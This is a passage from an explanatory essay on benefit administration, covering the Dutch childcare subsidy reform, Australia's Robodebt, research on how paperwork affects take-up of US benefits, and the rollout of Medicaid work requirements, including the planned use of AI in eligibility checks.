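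Replacing the income test with a flat rate would also let a second earner keep the whole benefit when she works an extra day, instead of losing part of it as income rises. This is one reason the government expects parents to work more.

### Changes that count only for the future

The fifth choice does the most to prevent another scandal. The agency will check whether parents meet the conditions before it pays any subsidy, and again from time to time. If a later check finds that a parent no longer qualifies, the subsidy stops, but the parent repays nothing.

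Suppose a parent receives a subsidy of €1,500 a month and stops qualifying in March, but the agency doesn't find out until September. Leaving aside any grace period, she would owe about €9,000 under the present benefit, while under the new rule the government would bear that loss.

How much the government overpays depends on how often it checks whether parents still qualify. If parents stop qualifying at random times and the agency checks every *n* months, it overpays for *n*/2 months on average. That is €2,250 per parent who stops qualifying with quarterly checks, and €9,000 with annual checks. Providers report only changes in hours and price, and parents have little financial reason to report that they have stopped working, so the agency has to find this out through its own checks. More frequent checks reduce overpayments but give the agency more occasions to stop a subsidy by mistake.

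A parent whose subsidy stops by mistake would still have to pay the full price of about €1,570 a month until the agency corrects it, or give up the childcare place and perhaps not get it back. But she would notice within weeks, while she still has her payslips, instead of receiving a demand for several years' money at once. In the break-even rule for a check on a million claimants, the change reduces the harm from each false alarm but not the number of false alarms.

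A government could also adopt this rule without the rest of the reform. It could keep the income test, set each month's benefit from the latest known income and never correct it afterwards. It would then overpay families whose income was rising and underpay those whose income was falling, who would have good reason to object. A flat rate avoids this problem because it does not depend on income.

### Who still has to prove that they work

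The subsidy remains limited to parents who do paid work or something that should lead to it, such as a degree course or a civic integration course for immigrants. There is no minimum number of hours, and the Raad van State observed that without one the requirement barely distinguishes between parents. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *VVD-minister Aartsen laat jou een kinderopvangstelsel van bijna 9 miljard per jaar* (2026) quotes this remark from the full advice. The article is partisan, attacks the plan as too expensive and calls for a stricter test.

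According to the same article, the government's own explanatory notes report that people who work with the system strongly want to drop the requirement. They say it puts parents off, holds back children's development and complicates administration. Dropping it would cost an extra €0.5 billion a year, compared with about €3.7 billion for the rest of the reform. In the summary of its *Advies over de Wet financiering kinderopvang* (2026), the Raad van State recommends that the government reconsider the requirement.

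Even a loose test needs someone to decide what counts as work. In September 2026 the government had to propose adding doctoral candidates to the groups who qualify for the existing benefit (1848.nl, *Ontwerpbesluit tot wijziging van het Besluit kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2026). In October, Ceulemans asked the government in a lower house motion to explore a stricter requirement that better matches the hours parents work (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans*, 2026). That would bring back a judgment the government dropped in 2023.

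The work requirement may exclude the families whose children would gain most from childcare. In Universiteit Leiden's *Will free childcare for working parents help the right people?*, the economist Egbert Jongen says that international research finds formal childcare especially beneficial for children from disadvantaged families. Some of these children can attend separate preschool programmes instead. An agency that applies the requirement perfectly will still refuse their parents the subsidy, and those refusals will count as correct in its error statistics.

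The case for keeping the work requirement rests mainly on cost and limited nursery places. The subsidy exists partly to help parents work, and a full nursery can only take an unemployed parent's child by turning away or delaying another child.

### What providers take on

Providers will apply for the subsidy, receive it and report changes in hours and price. The agency will pay according to the hours in the contract. This moves a lot of paperwork from 719,000 parents to organisations with offices and software. The smallest providers may have little of either, and the government is building a basic IT tool for them.

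Eurydice's *Netherlands* (2026), a summary of the draft bill, says that the new system will reduce administration for providers, but the ministers acknowledged in their April letter that the accounting burden will grow because providers will have to satisfy both Dutch subsidy law and European rules on state aid. The government wants to designate childcare as a service of general economic interest, meaning a service that governments may subsidise because the market would not supply it adequately. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2026) explains that the designation is meant to avoid unlawful state aid. It would come with a legal cap on senior managers' pay. Part of the sector opposes these rules, from which childminders would be exempt.

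The risk of fraud also moves to providers, which could invent contracts or inflate hours and collect 95.6 percent of the price for each false entry. The Raad van State asked the government to give more attention to waste and fraud and raised questions about how officials would supervise providers and enforce the rules. Dienst Toeslagen, the successor to the office that ran the old benefit, will do both.

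Under the bill, childminding agencies will also receive subsidies. In the scandal, when officials suspected an agency, they went after its clients, because parents were the legal recipients of the money. Now they would have to pursue the agency. It is far better for the agency to bear this risk, although parents could still lose their childcare if a provider had to repay a large sum and closed.

Ministers had researchers test whether ordinary parents could cope with the design. According to the Tweede Kamer letter of November 2025, the researchers concluded that nearly all could and advised the government to introduce it as soon as possible. The result is encouraging because the design was meant to relieve parents, but it offers little evidence about providers.

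### Who pays and who gains

The Raad van State puts total spending under the new system at about €9 billion a year and expects demand for childcare to rise by 23 percent. Very roughly, €2.2 billion of the extra €3.7 billion would replace fees that parents pay today, and most of the rest would buy additional care. This estimate assumes that the 68 percent average reimbursement for day care applies to all kinds of childcare. Last year's €5.4 billion would then have supported about €8 billion worth of care, and reimbursing 95.6 percent of that same care would cost €7.6 billion.

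Middle- and high-income families pay most of the fees that the new system replaces. For example, a low-income family with a childcare bill of €20,000 a year now gets 96 percent back and pays €800, while a higher-income family with the same bill gets half back and pays €10,000. Under the new system both pay €880. The higher-income family gains €9,120 a year and the low-income family loses €80, although it no longer risks having to repay an advance. To smooth the change, the government has been raising the reimbursement percentages for higher incomes each year since 2025.

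The poorer family's €80 comes from a late change. The plan had promised 96 percent since 2022, but in September 2026 the cabinet lowered the rate to 95.6 percent because running and supervising the new system would cost more than expected. Dagblad010's *Eigen bijdrage ouders bijna gratis kinderopvang 2029 iets hoger* (2026), a report from the news agency ANP, adds that the new system costs about €60 million a year more than the benefit. It does not itemise the sum, but the figure probably covers running costs and supervision, since it directly follows the explanation about them and the full cost of the reform is some sixty times larger. At the expected level of spending, the lower rate would save roughly €38 million a year, which would cover part of the €60 million. If so, dropping the income test has not made the system cheaper to administer, although it has made it simpler for parents.

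Higher demand may also leave some families without a place. The sector was short of staff even before the reform. A labour market forecast from late 2024 put the shortage for 2025 at 7,000 to 8,000 people and projected that it would grow with or without the new system, according to a parliamentary document copied on berthub.eu. The cabinet accepts that prices may rise and waiting lists lengthen, and that parents on lower incomes may suffer most. They may be less able to pay the part of the price above the legal maximum, which the subsidy does not cover. If the maximum were €11 an hour and a nursery charged €12, parents would pay €1.48 an hour instead of €0.48. Recent research found that the present maximum is already below the cost of providing care.

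An income test gives poorer families some priority by making their care cheaper. Without it, all working parents compete for the same places at nearly the same price, and places go to those who signed up earliest or can pay the surcharge. The Raad van State pointed out that the subsidy gives the government no means of encouraging new places where they are scarce, and asked what the government would do if supply fell behind. Nursery waiting lists, rather than the tax authority, could then determine who gets childcare, and nobody would have to give parents reasons.

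### Where the bill stands

The Raad van State adopted its advice on 4 November 2026 and published it five days later. It endorsed direct payment and agreed that reclaims from parents would end. It also found that the bill was not aimed at the wider purposes of childcare policy, which are to get more parents into work and help young children develop. Given the money involved, it asked for more attention to child development.

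The government had expected to send the bill to the lower house between July and September 2026, but had not done so when the advice came out. It must answer the advice before both houses can vote. The Raad van State also doubted whether the year set aside for testing the system in practice was realistic, since the tests may lead to further changes in the law. More than thirty organisations, including the public-education association VOO, have urged ministers and parliament to keep the money and the 2029 date. The more immediate worry is money, because the cabinet has cut €350 million from the budget for raising the percentages in 2027, and in September it had no majority in sight for the ministry's budget.

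### Australia changed the question about income

Australia kept its income test, and its scandal came from a cheaper way of applying it. Unemployment benefit there depends on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals from employers. From 2016, a government programme known as Robodebt divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job would average A$1,000, so the system would flag her as having underreported her income while unemployed. She then had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be years old. The government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt was invalid. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the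 scheme in 2023.

The Australian parliament meanwhile changed what claimants had to report. Under the old rule they declared income for the fortnight in which they earned it. A shop worker whose pay period straddled two benefit fortnights had to work out how much of her wages belonged to each, sometimes before she had a payslip. Since 7 December 2020 claimants have reported wages when the employer pays them, so nobody needs to judge when the work took place. The benefits agency can fill in much of the form from the payroll data that employers send to the tax office each payday. The British Universal Credit also counts wages by payment date, which caused trouble when paydays came early or every four weeks, but the Australian law spreads pay that covers more than a fortnight over a period of the same length.

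The best evidence for the change is that trained staff had been doing the work it ended incorrectly. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had unlawfully split payslips between fortnights from at least 2003 until the new rule took effect in 2020, and that about 100,000 debts or suspected debts needed review as a result. The evidence on savings is weaker. The government forecast savings of A$2.1 billion over several years, but this is not a measured result. Comparing debts before and after the rule cannot isolate its effect, because it began during the pandemic and about a year after the agency had stopped relying on averaging alone. The new rule also applies only to wages paid since it took effect, so it does not cover the earlier debts in the Ombudsman's backlog.

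## What happened when benefit paperwork was removed

The Dutch and Australian agencies pursued parents and jobseekers who had claimed a benefit, but millions of Americans who qualify for one never receive it. *Can We Automate the Safety Net?* (Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond, 2026) reports that about 15 million people, most of the uninsured, had no health insurance in 2022 although they qualified for free or subsidised cover. In a given year, roughly 7 million eligible people do not get SNAP food aid, and another 5 million do not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The unclaimed credits total about $7 billion, or $1,400 a person.

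These programmes generally pay only people who apply, and recipients must regularly prove they still qualify. Universal free school meals and the Dutch reform both drop the income test. A less drastic option is to keep the test and remove the paperwork, but some economists think the paperwork is useful.

### The case for making people apply

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the word *ordeal* for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that does nobody any direct good. Tedious administrative procedures were one of their examples. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another would gain only 10. If applying takes away 11 units, the first person still applies, for a net gain of 89, and the second doesn't, so the government identifies the needier person without investigating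 either of them.

The two people together lose 21 units, 11 in wasted effort and 10 in a payment that one of them no longer gets. The government saves that payment. If it gives the money to the needier person and she gains more than 21 units from it, the ordeal was worthwhile. The argument holds even if the person who stays away is eligible and honest, as long as he has less to gain.

Which of the two people applies depends on how burdensome applying is for each. If the needier one reads poorly and has no car, the burden might be 105 units for her and 5 for the other, who fills in the form over lunch. Then only he applies. The same happens if she has no idea how much the benefit is worth. The theory allows either result, so we have to look at what happens when an agency adds or removes a step.

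### Eligible people who never apply

*Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of error. Some eligible people never apply, some apply but the agency wrongly refuses them, and some ineligible people receive benefits. The first two are exclusion errors, and the third is an inclusion error.

In their model, an agency that asks for more interviews and documents gets a more accurate picture of each applicant but makes applying more expensive. If people do not mind risk, a person applies when

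chance of approval × value of the benefit > cost of applying.

More paperwork can reduce wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, but it can also increase the number of eligible people who never apply. Kleven and Kopczuk find that the best programme a government can design on a limited budget is either universal or complicated.

A better classifier can avoid this trade-off by getting more accurate answers from the same forms, but it can only correct decisions about people who have applied. In 2012, 42 percent of eligible Americans aged 60 and over received SNAP, compared with 83 percent of all eligible people, according to *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019). In the paper's Pennsylvania experiment, about 75 percent of applications succeeded. If that rate held nationally and, very generously, every refusal was a mistake, then of 1,000 eligible older people, 560 would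 have applied, 420 would have received SNAP and 140 would have been wrongly refused. A perfect classifier would raise take-up from 42 to 56 percent, and the 440 people who had not applied would still receive no SNAP.

More accurate decisions could also encourage people to apply by raising their chance of approval, but this effect is probably small for SNAP. The average benefit for an older recipient was about $1,500 a year, and the average application took five hours, according to a survey from the late 1990s. Even with a 75 percent chance of approval, an application was worth $225 an hour in the first year. Most people who don't apply despite that return probably don't know about the benefit, expect far less from it, or find applying much harder than one would expect from the time it takes.

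Some programmes do need better judgments. Kleven and Kopczuk cite estimates that about 60 percent of rejections and 20 percent of awards in US disability insurance are wrong. They also warn that surveys often cannot distinguish eligible people who never applied from those who were refused, so published take-up rates reflect both.

### Letters and help with the form

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo randomly divided 31,888 people in Pennsylvania into three equal groups. All were aged 60 or over and had Medicaid but not SNAP, and therefore probably qualified for SNAP. The control group got nothing. The second group received a letter from the state in early 2016 explaining that they probably qualified, with a number to call, and a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The third group received almost the same letter and postcard, but their calls went to Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff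 filled in the application, helped to collect documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions.

Nine months later, 6 percent of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got only letters and 18 percent of those who got letters and help. The letters cost about $20 for each additional person enrolled, and letters with help cost about $60. Applications succeeded at about the same rate in all three groups, so the help raised enrolment by producing more applications.

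The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher net incomes, fewer chronic illnesses and fewer hospital visits than people in the control group who enrolled on their own. This supports Nichols and Zeckhauser, since the paperwork had been keeping out people who needed food aid less. But about 70 percent of the people who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Some may not have opened their mail. The experiment measures who responds to an offer of help, and those people may be quite different from the people who would gain if the state enrolled them without an application.

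### Closed disability offices

The reverse happened when the Social Security Administration closed local offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. These offices help people file claims but do not make the medical decisions, so the closures did not change who qualified. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office closed at least two years later. Applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent, and the effect lasted for at least two years.

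After the closures, the share of remaining applicants whom officials approved fell by about 7 percent, since 0.84 ÷ 0.90 is 0.93. In the comparison areas officials approved about 55 of every 100 applicants, so a fall of that size would leave about 51. The share would have risen if the closures had mostly put off people with weak claims.

The closures reduced applications by only 3 percent among the most severely disabled people and by 5 percent among people whose claims would never succeed. Applications fell much more among people between these extremes, by 34 percent among those whom officials approve only on appeal and by 17 percent among those whom they approve at the first attempt but think might recover. People who had not finished high school were nearly three times as likely as college graduates to be deterred from applying.

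Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices, only 4 percent to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. They estimate that the social costs of the closures were 5.4 times the benefits, assuming that everyone the agency would approve deserves the money. If only the most severe cases count as deserving, the closures are a net gain.

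### An interview that decides nothing

People who already receive a benefit face paperwork too. SNAP recipients in San Francisco had to recertify, usually once a year, by sending in a form and proof of income and completing an interview with a caseworker. The interview was meant to help them with the process, not to determine whether they were eligible, but federal rules made it compulsory, so an eligible household that missed it lost its food aid.

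The county assigned interview dates in rotation, which made them as good as random. Everyone had until the last day of the month to finish, so a household with an interview on the 3rd had weeks to reschedule a missed call, while one with an interview on the 27th had a few days. Homonoff and Somerville (2020) compared these households in *Program Recertification Costs*, using the county's records of about 40,000 cases between 2014 and 2016. Households with interviews at the end of the month were 10 percentage points, or 22 percent, less likely to recertify than those with interviews at the start. The date would have made no difference if the only households that failed were those that no longer qualified.

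About three-quarters of the households that lost SNAP because of a late appointment date were back on it within weeks. The others stayed off for at least a year and could lose up to about $2,000 a person. The county also had to process new applications from those who came back, and a case that leaves and returns can cost twice as much to administer as one that recertifies normally. These households failed recertification because they missed an appointment, so a better model of household income would not have prevented any of this.

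### Why the studies disagree

The Pennsylvania letters brought in people who were better off than the usual recipient, the office closures kept out people with good claims and little education, and the late interviews removed people who were about as needy as the average recipient. The results differ partly because each step requires a different ability. People who open a letter and call in response tend to be coping fairly well already. A local office matters most to people who need help with a long medical form. Missing a phone appointment is mostly a matter of attention, and Homonoff and Somerville had no reason to expect attention to vary with household income.

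The studies also measure need differently. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared benefit amounts and health among people who were all likely to qualify. Deshpande and Li looked mainly at whether the agency would have approved the claim. By that standard the closures made targeting worse, though most people with the most severe conditions still received benefits.

Who drops out also depends on whether the paperwork comes at application or at recertification. When Indiana moved its welfare programmes to an automated system run by IBM, less needy people dropped out at application and needier people dropped out at recertification, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. An average over both stages would hide this difference. The fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state got rid of the system.

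California used to require SNAP households to file a report every quarter, and Unrath studied what happened when the state dropped the requirement. The report had mostly deterred higher earners and less needy people, as the ordeal argument predicts. Dropping it still left society better off, because checking the reports cost more than the better targeting saved. Even paperwork that keeps out the right people is justified only if the benefit of the sorting exceeds both the agency's costs and the losses to eligible people who give up.

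### Free tuition without the forms

Some redesigns remove a step for everyone in a target group instead of helping people through it. The University of Michigan already met the full financial need of its students, and for those from families earning less than $30,000 it was the cheapest four-year college in the state. But students learned what they would pay only after applying, being admitted and filling in financial aid forms, and many poor students with excellent grades never applied.

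Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Gap*, worked with the university to offer aid before pupils applied. In the autumns of 2015 and 2016 they used state records to find about 2,000 final-year pupils a year with good grades and test scores who qualified for subsidised school meals. Pupils at a randomly chosen half of the 500 schools received a packet promising four years of free tuition and fees if the university admitted them. They did not have to prove their income or fill in any aid form to get this award, called the HAIL scholarship.

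Among pupils with the offer, 68 percent applied to the University of Michigan, compared with 26 percent of those without it. The share who enrolled at a highly selective college rose from 12 to 27 percent, and the whole increase was at Michigan. Students who enrolled there received nearly the same aid with or without the offer. A more accurate aid formula would not have helped the pupils who never applied, and the university was already calculating the right amounts for those who did.

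The offer combined less paperwork with an early guarantee, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Burland, Dynarski and colleagues later compared an unconditional offer of free tuition with one that required proof of need. The unconditional offer substantially increased applications and enrolment, while the conditional one had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment. Students who have to prove need face both a form and the possibility of refusal, and the researchers think this uncertainty is a large part of the problem.

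The offer's effect on enrolment has shrunk as more families have learned how much aid is available. In a 2019 experiment, the offer raised enrolment by 9 percentage points, down from 15, because more students without the offer were applying and getting in, according to The Hechinger Report.

*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports degree results for the students who received the first offers. The offer raised the share with a bachelor's degree after four years by 4 percentage points but made no difference after six. It had a larger effect on where students got their degrees, making them 12 points more likely to hold one from a highly selective college. The projected earnings gains of 18 to 25 percent are less certain because they are based on the average earnings of each college's former students, which partly reflect who attends.

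The university still judged each application, and it admitted 46 percent of the eligible pupils who applied. It also still needed to know which pupils were poor, but it took that from school meal records. Free tuition no longer depended on the forms, but university staff urged the scholarship students to fill them in anyway. Of those who enrolled, 99 percent did, which substantially increased their aid.

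### Health insurance by default

Massachusetts is a rare example of a government withdrawing automatic enrolment. Before federal health reform created insurance marketplaces nationwide, the state ran its own for people on lower incomes. Until 2009 it assigned a plan to people in the lowest income group who had qualified but had not picked one. In 2010 it suspended the policy, and people in that group had to choose a plan or go without coverage.

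*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025) compared this group with people on somewhat higher incomes who had never had automatic enrolment. Having to choose a plan cut new enrolment by 33 percent. An earlier version of the study estimated that a $470 rise in premiums would have the same effect. Yet choosing a plan was free, and the choice gave the state no information about whether a person qualified. The people it kept out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

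The ordeal argument works best for cash, where every recipient costs the government the same. It works less well for insurance, because the healthy people whom the paperwork kept out valued cover less but also cost less to insure. Suppose a healthy person values cover at $600 a year and costs the insurer $500, while a sick person values it at $6,000 and costs $5,500. Keeping the healthy person out loses $600 of value and saves only $500. It also raises the average cost of those who remain in the pool. An early analysis, *Automatic Choice and Health Insurance Market Outcomes*, found that the people whom the state enrolled automatically cost 43 percent less than average and got more of their care from emergency rooms and other "charity care".

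Massachusetts also kept people covered by default. When low-income members stopped paying their premiums, the state moved them to a free plan instead of cancelling their insurance. *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* (McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner, 2021) found that the state did this for 14 percent of members a year, and that the people who stayed were again healthier and cheaper to insure than average. A free plan makes this much easier, because a state that automatically enrols people in a plan with a premium will bill them for something they never asked for.

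### How automatic enrolment differs from removing the test

Automatic enrolment removes the application, but the state still checks eligibility, using its own records. It therefore affects the three kinds of error differently from using a better classifier or dropping the income test.

| | Eligible people who never apply | Eligible people whom the agency refuses | Ineligible people whom the agency pays |
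|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier, same forms | Almost unchanged | Fewer | Fewer |
| Automatic enrolment | Far fewer, except those missing from the records | Fewer if the records are accurate | More if the records are out of date |
| No income test | Few, if payment is automatic | None on grounds of income | None on grounds of income, but the bill is larger |

Removing the paperwork mainly changes what happens when something goes wrong. An applicant who loses a payslip gets nothing until she finds it, whereas a state that enrols people from last year's tax returns can overpay someone who has since had a pay rise.

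Suppose 100,000 people qualify for a benefit of $1,500 a year and 80 percent of them apply successfully, so 20,000 miss out. If the state enrols people automatically and its records cover 95 percent of those who qualify, only 5,000 miss out. If the records also include 5,000 people who do not qualify, the state overpays by $7.5 million but pays an additional $22.5 million to people who do. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a government considers each mistake. The assessment would also be very different if the state later demanded the $7.5 million back, because the recipients would owe money they had never asked for. Experts whom Scheffler and colleagues interviewed recommended planning in advance for people enrolled by mistake.

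In 2021 the US Internal Revenue Service used the previous year's tax returns to send monthly Child Tax Credit payments automatically to tens of millions of families. Child poverty fell to 5.2 percent, the lowest on record, but the automatic payments explain only part of the fall because Congress also expanded the credit that year. Summer EBT, which Congress made permanent in 2023, helps families buy food during the school holidays. It uses SNAP and school meal data to enrol children without a separate application.

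### Why more programmes don't do it

For a 2026 working paper, *Automating the Safety Net*, Scheffler and colleagues interviewed 28 policy experts, technologists and officials. They looked for people who had promoted automatic enrolment or helped set it up, so the interviews are good evidence about the obstacles but poor evidence about whether automatic enrolment is worthwhile.

Much of the difficulty comes from how legislators have written the rules. American programmes define households and income differently, as Kennan and Soka (2022) explain in *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code*, and states add their own variations. A record that a family qualifies for one programme therefore may not show whether it qualifies for another. Kennan and Soka want the federal government to use common definitions and publish the rules as software code, so that each state does not have to interpret them. The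 code would save work, but without common definitions a state would still need different information for each programme.

Some interviewees would go further and let anyone who qualifies for one programme qualify automatically for another. The second agency would then have no decision to make, but it would inherit all of the first agency's mistakes and cuts, as schools do when SNAP rolls shrink.

Governments often lack the facts they need to decide who qualifies. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo could say only that the 31,888 Pennsylvanians they studied probably qualified for SNAP, because eligibility also depends on details that applicants must report themselves, such as household expenses. Other programmes require an in-person assessment or data on monthly income that no agency collects. "You can't automate things you don't know", one expert told Scheffler and colleagues. States can buy income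 data from companies such as Equifax, but some experts would prefer the federal government to have employers report wages every payday, as Britain already does. A government could instead drop the requirement it can't check, which costs more but needs no new data.

Raising the share of people whom the state renews from existing records can also be harder where counties run Medicaid. In California, one expert said, it means making the same change 50 times and persuading 50 software vendors. Many states have neither the money nor the engineers for such work.

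Several interviewees also worried that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations, could use data shared between agencies for enrolment. Immigrant families may then avoid a programme meant to enrol them automatically. One expert suggested sharing only a marker that a person is eligible, without her income or other details. Less information could then leak, but the enrolling agency would still need her name and address, which are probably the most useful details for enforcement. A legal ban on other uses would offer more protection, although families would have to trust future governments to keep it.

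Automatic enrolment also depends on politicians seeing low take-up as a problem, and one interviewee said that half the political system would rather nobody had Medicaid. The 2025 federal budget law adds new paperwork to Medicaid, SNAP and the insurance marketplaces, and requires many Medicaid members to show that they work, as Arkansas did in 2018.

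## Medicaid work requirements and the software that checks them

The new work requirement adds a judgment about each person to Medicaid, which had never had a nationwide work test. Medicaid insures about 82 million people on low incomes. The states run it and share its cost, nearly $1 trillion in 2025, with the federal government. Since the 2010 health reform, most states have opened it to adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. This group has about 20 million members and costs about $200 billion a year, according to *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme.

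Until now, these adults qualified on income, household size, residence and immigration status. From 1 January 2027 they must also show that they spend 80 hours a month on work or a similar activity, unless they are exempt. States must check this when someone applies and at every renewal, and the same law increases renewals from one a year to two. About 18.5 million adults may have to pass the test, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026).

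### What a state has to judge

A state must first work out whether a person is exempt. The exemptions in CMS's summary of the June rule, *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), cover parents and carers of a disabled person or of a child aged 13 or under, people who are pregnant or have recently given birth, Native Americans, young adults who grew up in foster care, totally disabled veterans, people in addiction treatment, prisoners, and members of some SNAP households. They also cover the *medically frail*, whose health significantly impairs their ability to meet the requirement.

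If no exemption applies, the state checks what the person did in the months that count. She meets the requirement if she worked, volunteered or took part in a work programme for 80 hours, studied at least half-time, or earned $580. A state may also excuse people in temporary hardship, such as a hospital stay. If the state cannot confirm any of this, it must write to her and give her 30 days to reply. Someone then has to judge whether her reply is good enough.

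The $580 threshold equals 80 hours of pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. It makes the test much easier to automate, because employers report wages but mostly do not report hours. It also makes the test easier to pass. Nebraska's minimum wage is $15, so a worker there reaches $580 in 39 hours.

### Arkansas in 2018

CMS approved similar requirements in 13 states during President Trump's first term, but only Arkansas and Georgia put theirs into effect. Arkansas began in June 2018 with adults aged 30 to 49, who had to report their hours every month through a website. The site required an email address and an access code from a letter, and it closed every night at nine. The state did not take reports by phone until December. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage until the following January.

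Arkansas used its own records to excuse most people subject to its Medicaid work requirement from reporting. Most of the rest did not report, and by the end of 2018 more than 18,000 people had lost coverage, about one in four of those subject to the requirement. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019.

For a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed poor adults by phone in Arkansas and three other southern states, before the rule and again in late 2018. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, and employment did not rise. More than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about it. A 2020 follow-up found that employment still had not risen after 18 months and that coverage had recovered once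 the judge intervened.

Of every 100 people subject to the rule, fewer than five were failing to comply, but the state dropped about 25 from coverage. Even if everyone who was failing to comply was among the 25, at least 20 of the 25 should have kept their insurance. This rough estimate relies on what people told interviewers about their own work and health, but their answers would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Reviewing the reports people sent to the state more accurately could not have helped much, because most of those who lost coverage had not sent any.

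### What records can settle

The best argument for automation is that a state doesn't have to ask people for information it can find in its own records. The June rule requires states to search all the reliable information they have, including payroll data and a year of medical claims, before they ask a person for anything. Nebraska, the first state to apply the new test, checked its adult group in advance and found evidence of work or an exemption for 60 to 72 percent of members, according to *Medicaid Advisory Committee (MAC)* (2026), a presentation by the state health department, DHHS. It expected to ask the other 28 to 40 percent for information. For the whole country, CMS assumes that states will not be able to verify 8 million of the 20 million people from records, which is 40 percent, the pessimistic end of Nebraska's range.

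Suppose one in five people who get a letter qualify but fail to reply properly. If states send 8 million letters, 1.6 million eligible people would lose coverage. If better matching let states confirm 90 percent of people through records instead of 60 percent, they would send 2 million letters, and 400,000 eligible people would lose coverage. A state can pursue this large gain without waiting for Congress.

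How much a state can verify by matching records depends partly on which months count. Employers report wages to state unemployment offices by the quarter, so these records do not show what someone earned in a particular month. But if a woman earned $1,740 in a quarter, she must have earned at least a third of it, $580, in one of the three months. A state that accepts any one month can therefore pass her on quarterly data alone, but a state that requires the month before she applied cannot. Australia's Robodebt went wrong by using an average to infer what people had earned in every fortnight, whereas here the average is used only to show that at least one month was high enough.

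Some cases will remain however good the matching is. The people in this table are invented, but each has circumstances that the rule covers.

| Person | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner whose clients pay cash | No wages | Whether she worked 80 hours |
| A volunteer at a food bank | Nothing | Whether he gave 80 hours |
| A woman raising her sister's son | The boy, on his mother's file | Who looks after him |
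| A man with depression | A diagnosis and a prescription | Whether it keeps him from working |
| A new applicant with untreated back pain | No medical claims | Whether she is ill at all |

New applicants are particularly hard to judge from records. Unlike someone who has been on Medicaid for years, an applicant who has been uninsured may have no file of diagnoses and prescriptions because she could not afford a doctor.

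Medical frailty is also hard to check, because claims do not record whether a person can hold a job. A person generally qualifies by being blind or disabled, or by having a substance use disorder, a disabling mental health condition, a serious developmental disability or a serious and complex illness. Nebraska published a list of thousands of conditions that exempt people, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. Software can compare claims with such a list in seconds, but two people with the same diagnosis can differ in whether they can hold a job. The June rule forbids states to recheck an exemption between renewals unless they have information that it has changed, so one match should last six months.

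### Old systems, new rules

States already use eligibility software, and many depend on private contractors for it. Governing reports that the contracts routinely run to hundreds of millions of dollars and that many of the systems have made errors that cut off people who qualified. When states resumed renewals in 2023 after a pandemic pause, CMS found that systems in about 30 states were checking eligibility by household instead of by person, so children who still qualified lost coverage because a parent had not returned a form. States had to restore coverage to nearly half a million people.

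The new test adds to the work these systems must do. States had already committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors when CMS published its rule on 1 June, seven months before the deadline. A consultant who advises states called the rule a "significant policy pivot" from what they had expected, and Governing reports that it will force them to scrap months of work. Whether a state may take people's word is disputed. *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, cites a survey in which 29 of 43 states planned to accept self-declarations and only five had ruled them out. The centre, a critic of the policy, argues that federal officials cannot lawfully forbid self-declarations. Under the June rule, a state that finds nothing reliable in its records may accept other information until the end of 2027, but from 2028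 it must demand documents whenever they are reasonably available. States therefore have to build one process for 2027 and plan another for 2028.

Administering a work requirement can cost more than the care it controls access to. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2025 that Georgia had spent about twice as much on administering its work programme as on medical care for the people in it. Georgia had to pay for new software for a small programme, so a large state would probably spend less on administration relative to care.

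Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that six state agencies have committed to using AI for the checks and 21 more are considering it. It summarises an article by law professor Michelle Mello and doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy, who think AI is suited to tasks with a clear answer, such as looking up a county's unemployment rate or finding the hours on a scanned payslip, and that staff should handle uncertain cases. They think using AI to decide who is medically frail is much riskier.

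Mello and Nagireddy also point out that a predictive tool forces a state to choose between wrongly excluding more people and wrongly including more, and that wrongly including people may bring federal enforcement. A state could limit the damage by letting software approve people but never refuse them. A wrong approval would then cost the state some money, and anyone the software can't approve would go to a caseworker. This doesn't help people who don't answer the caseworker's letter.

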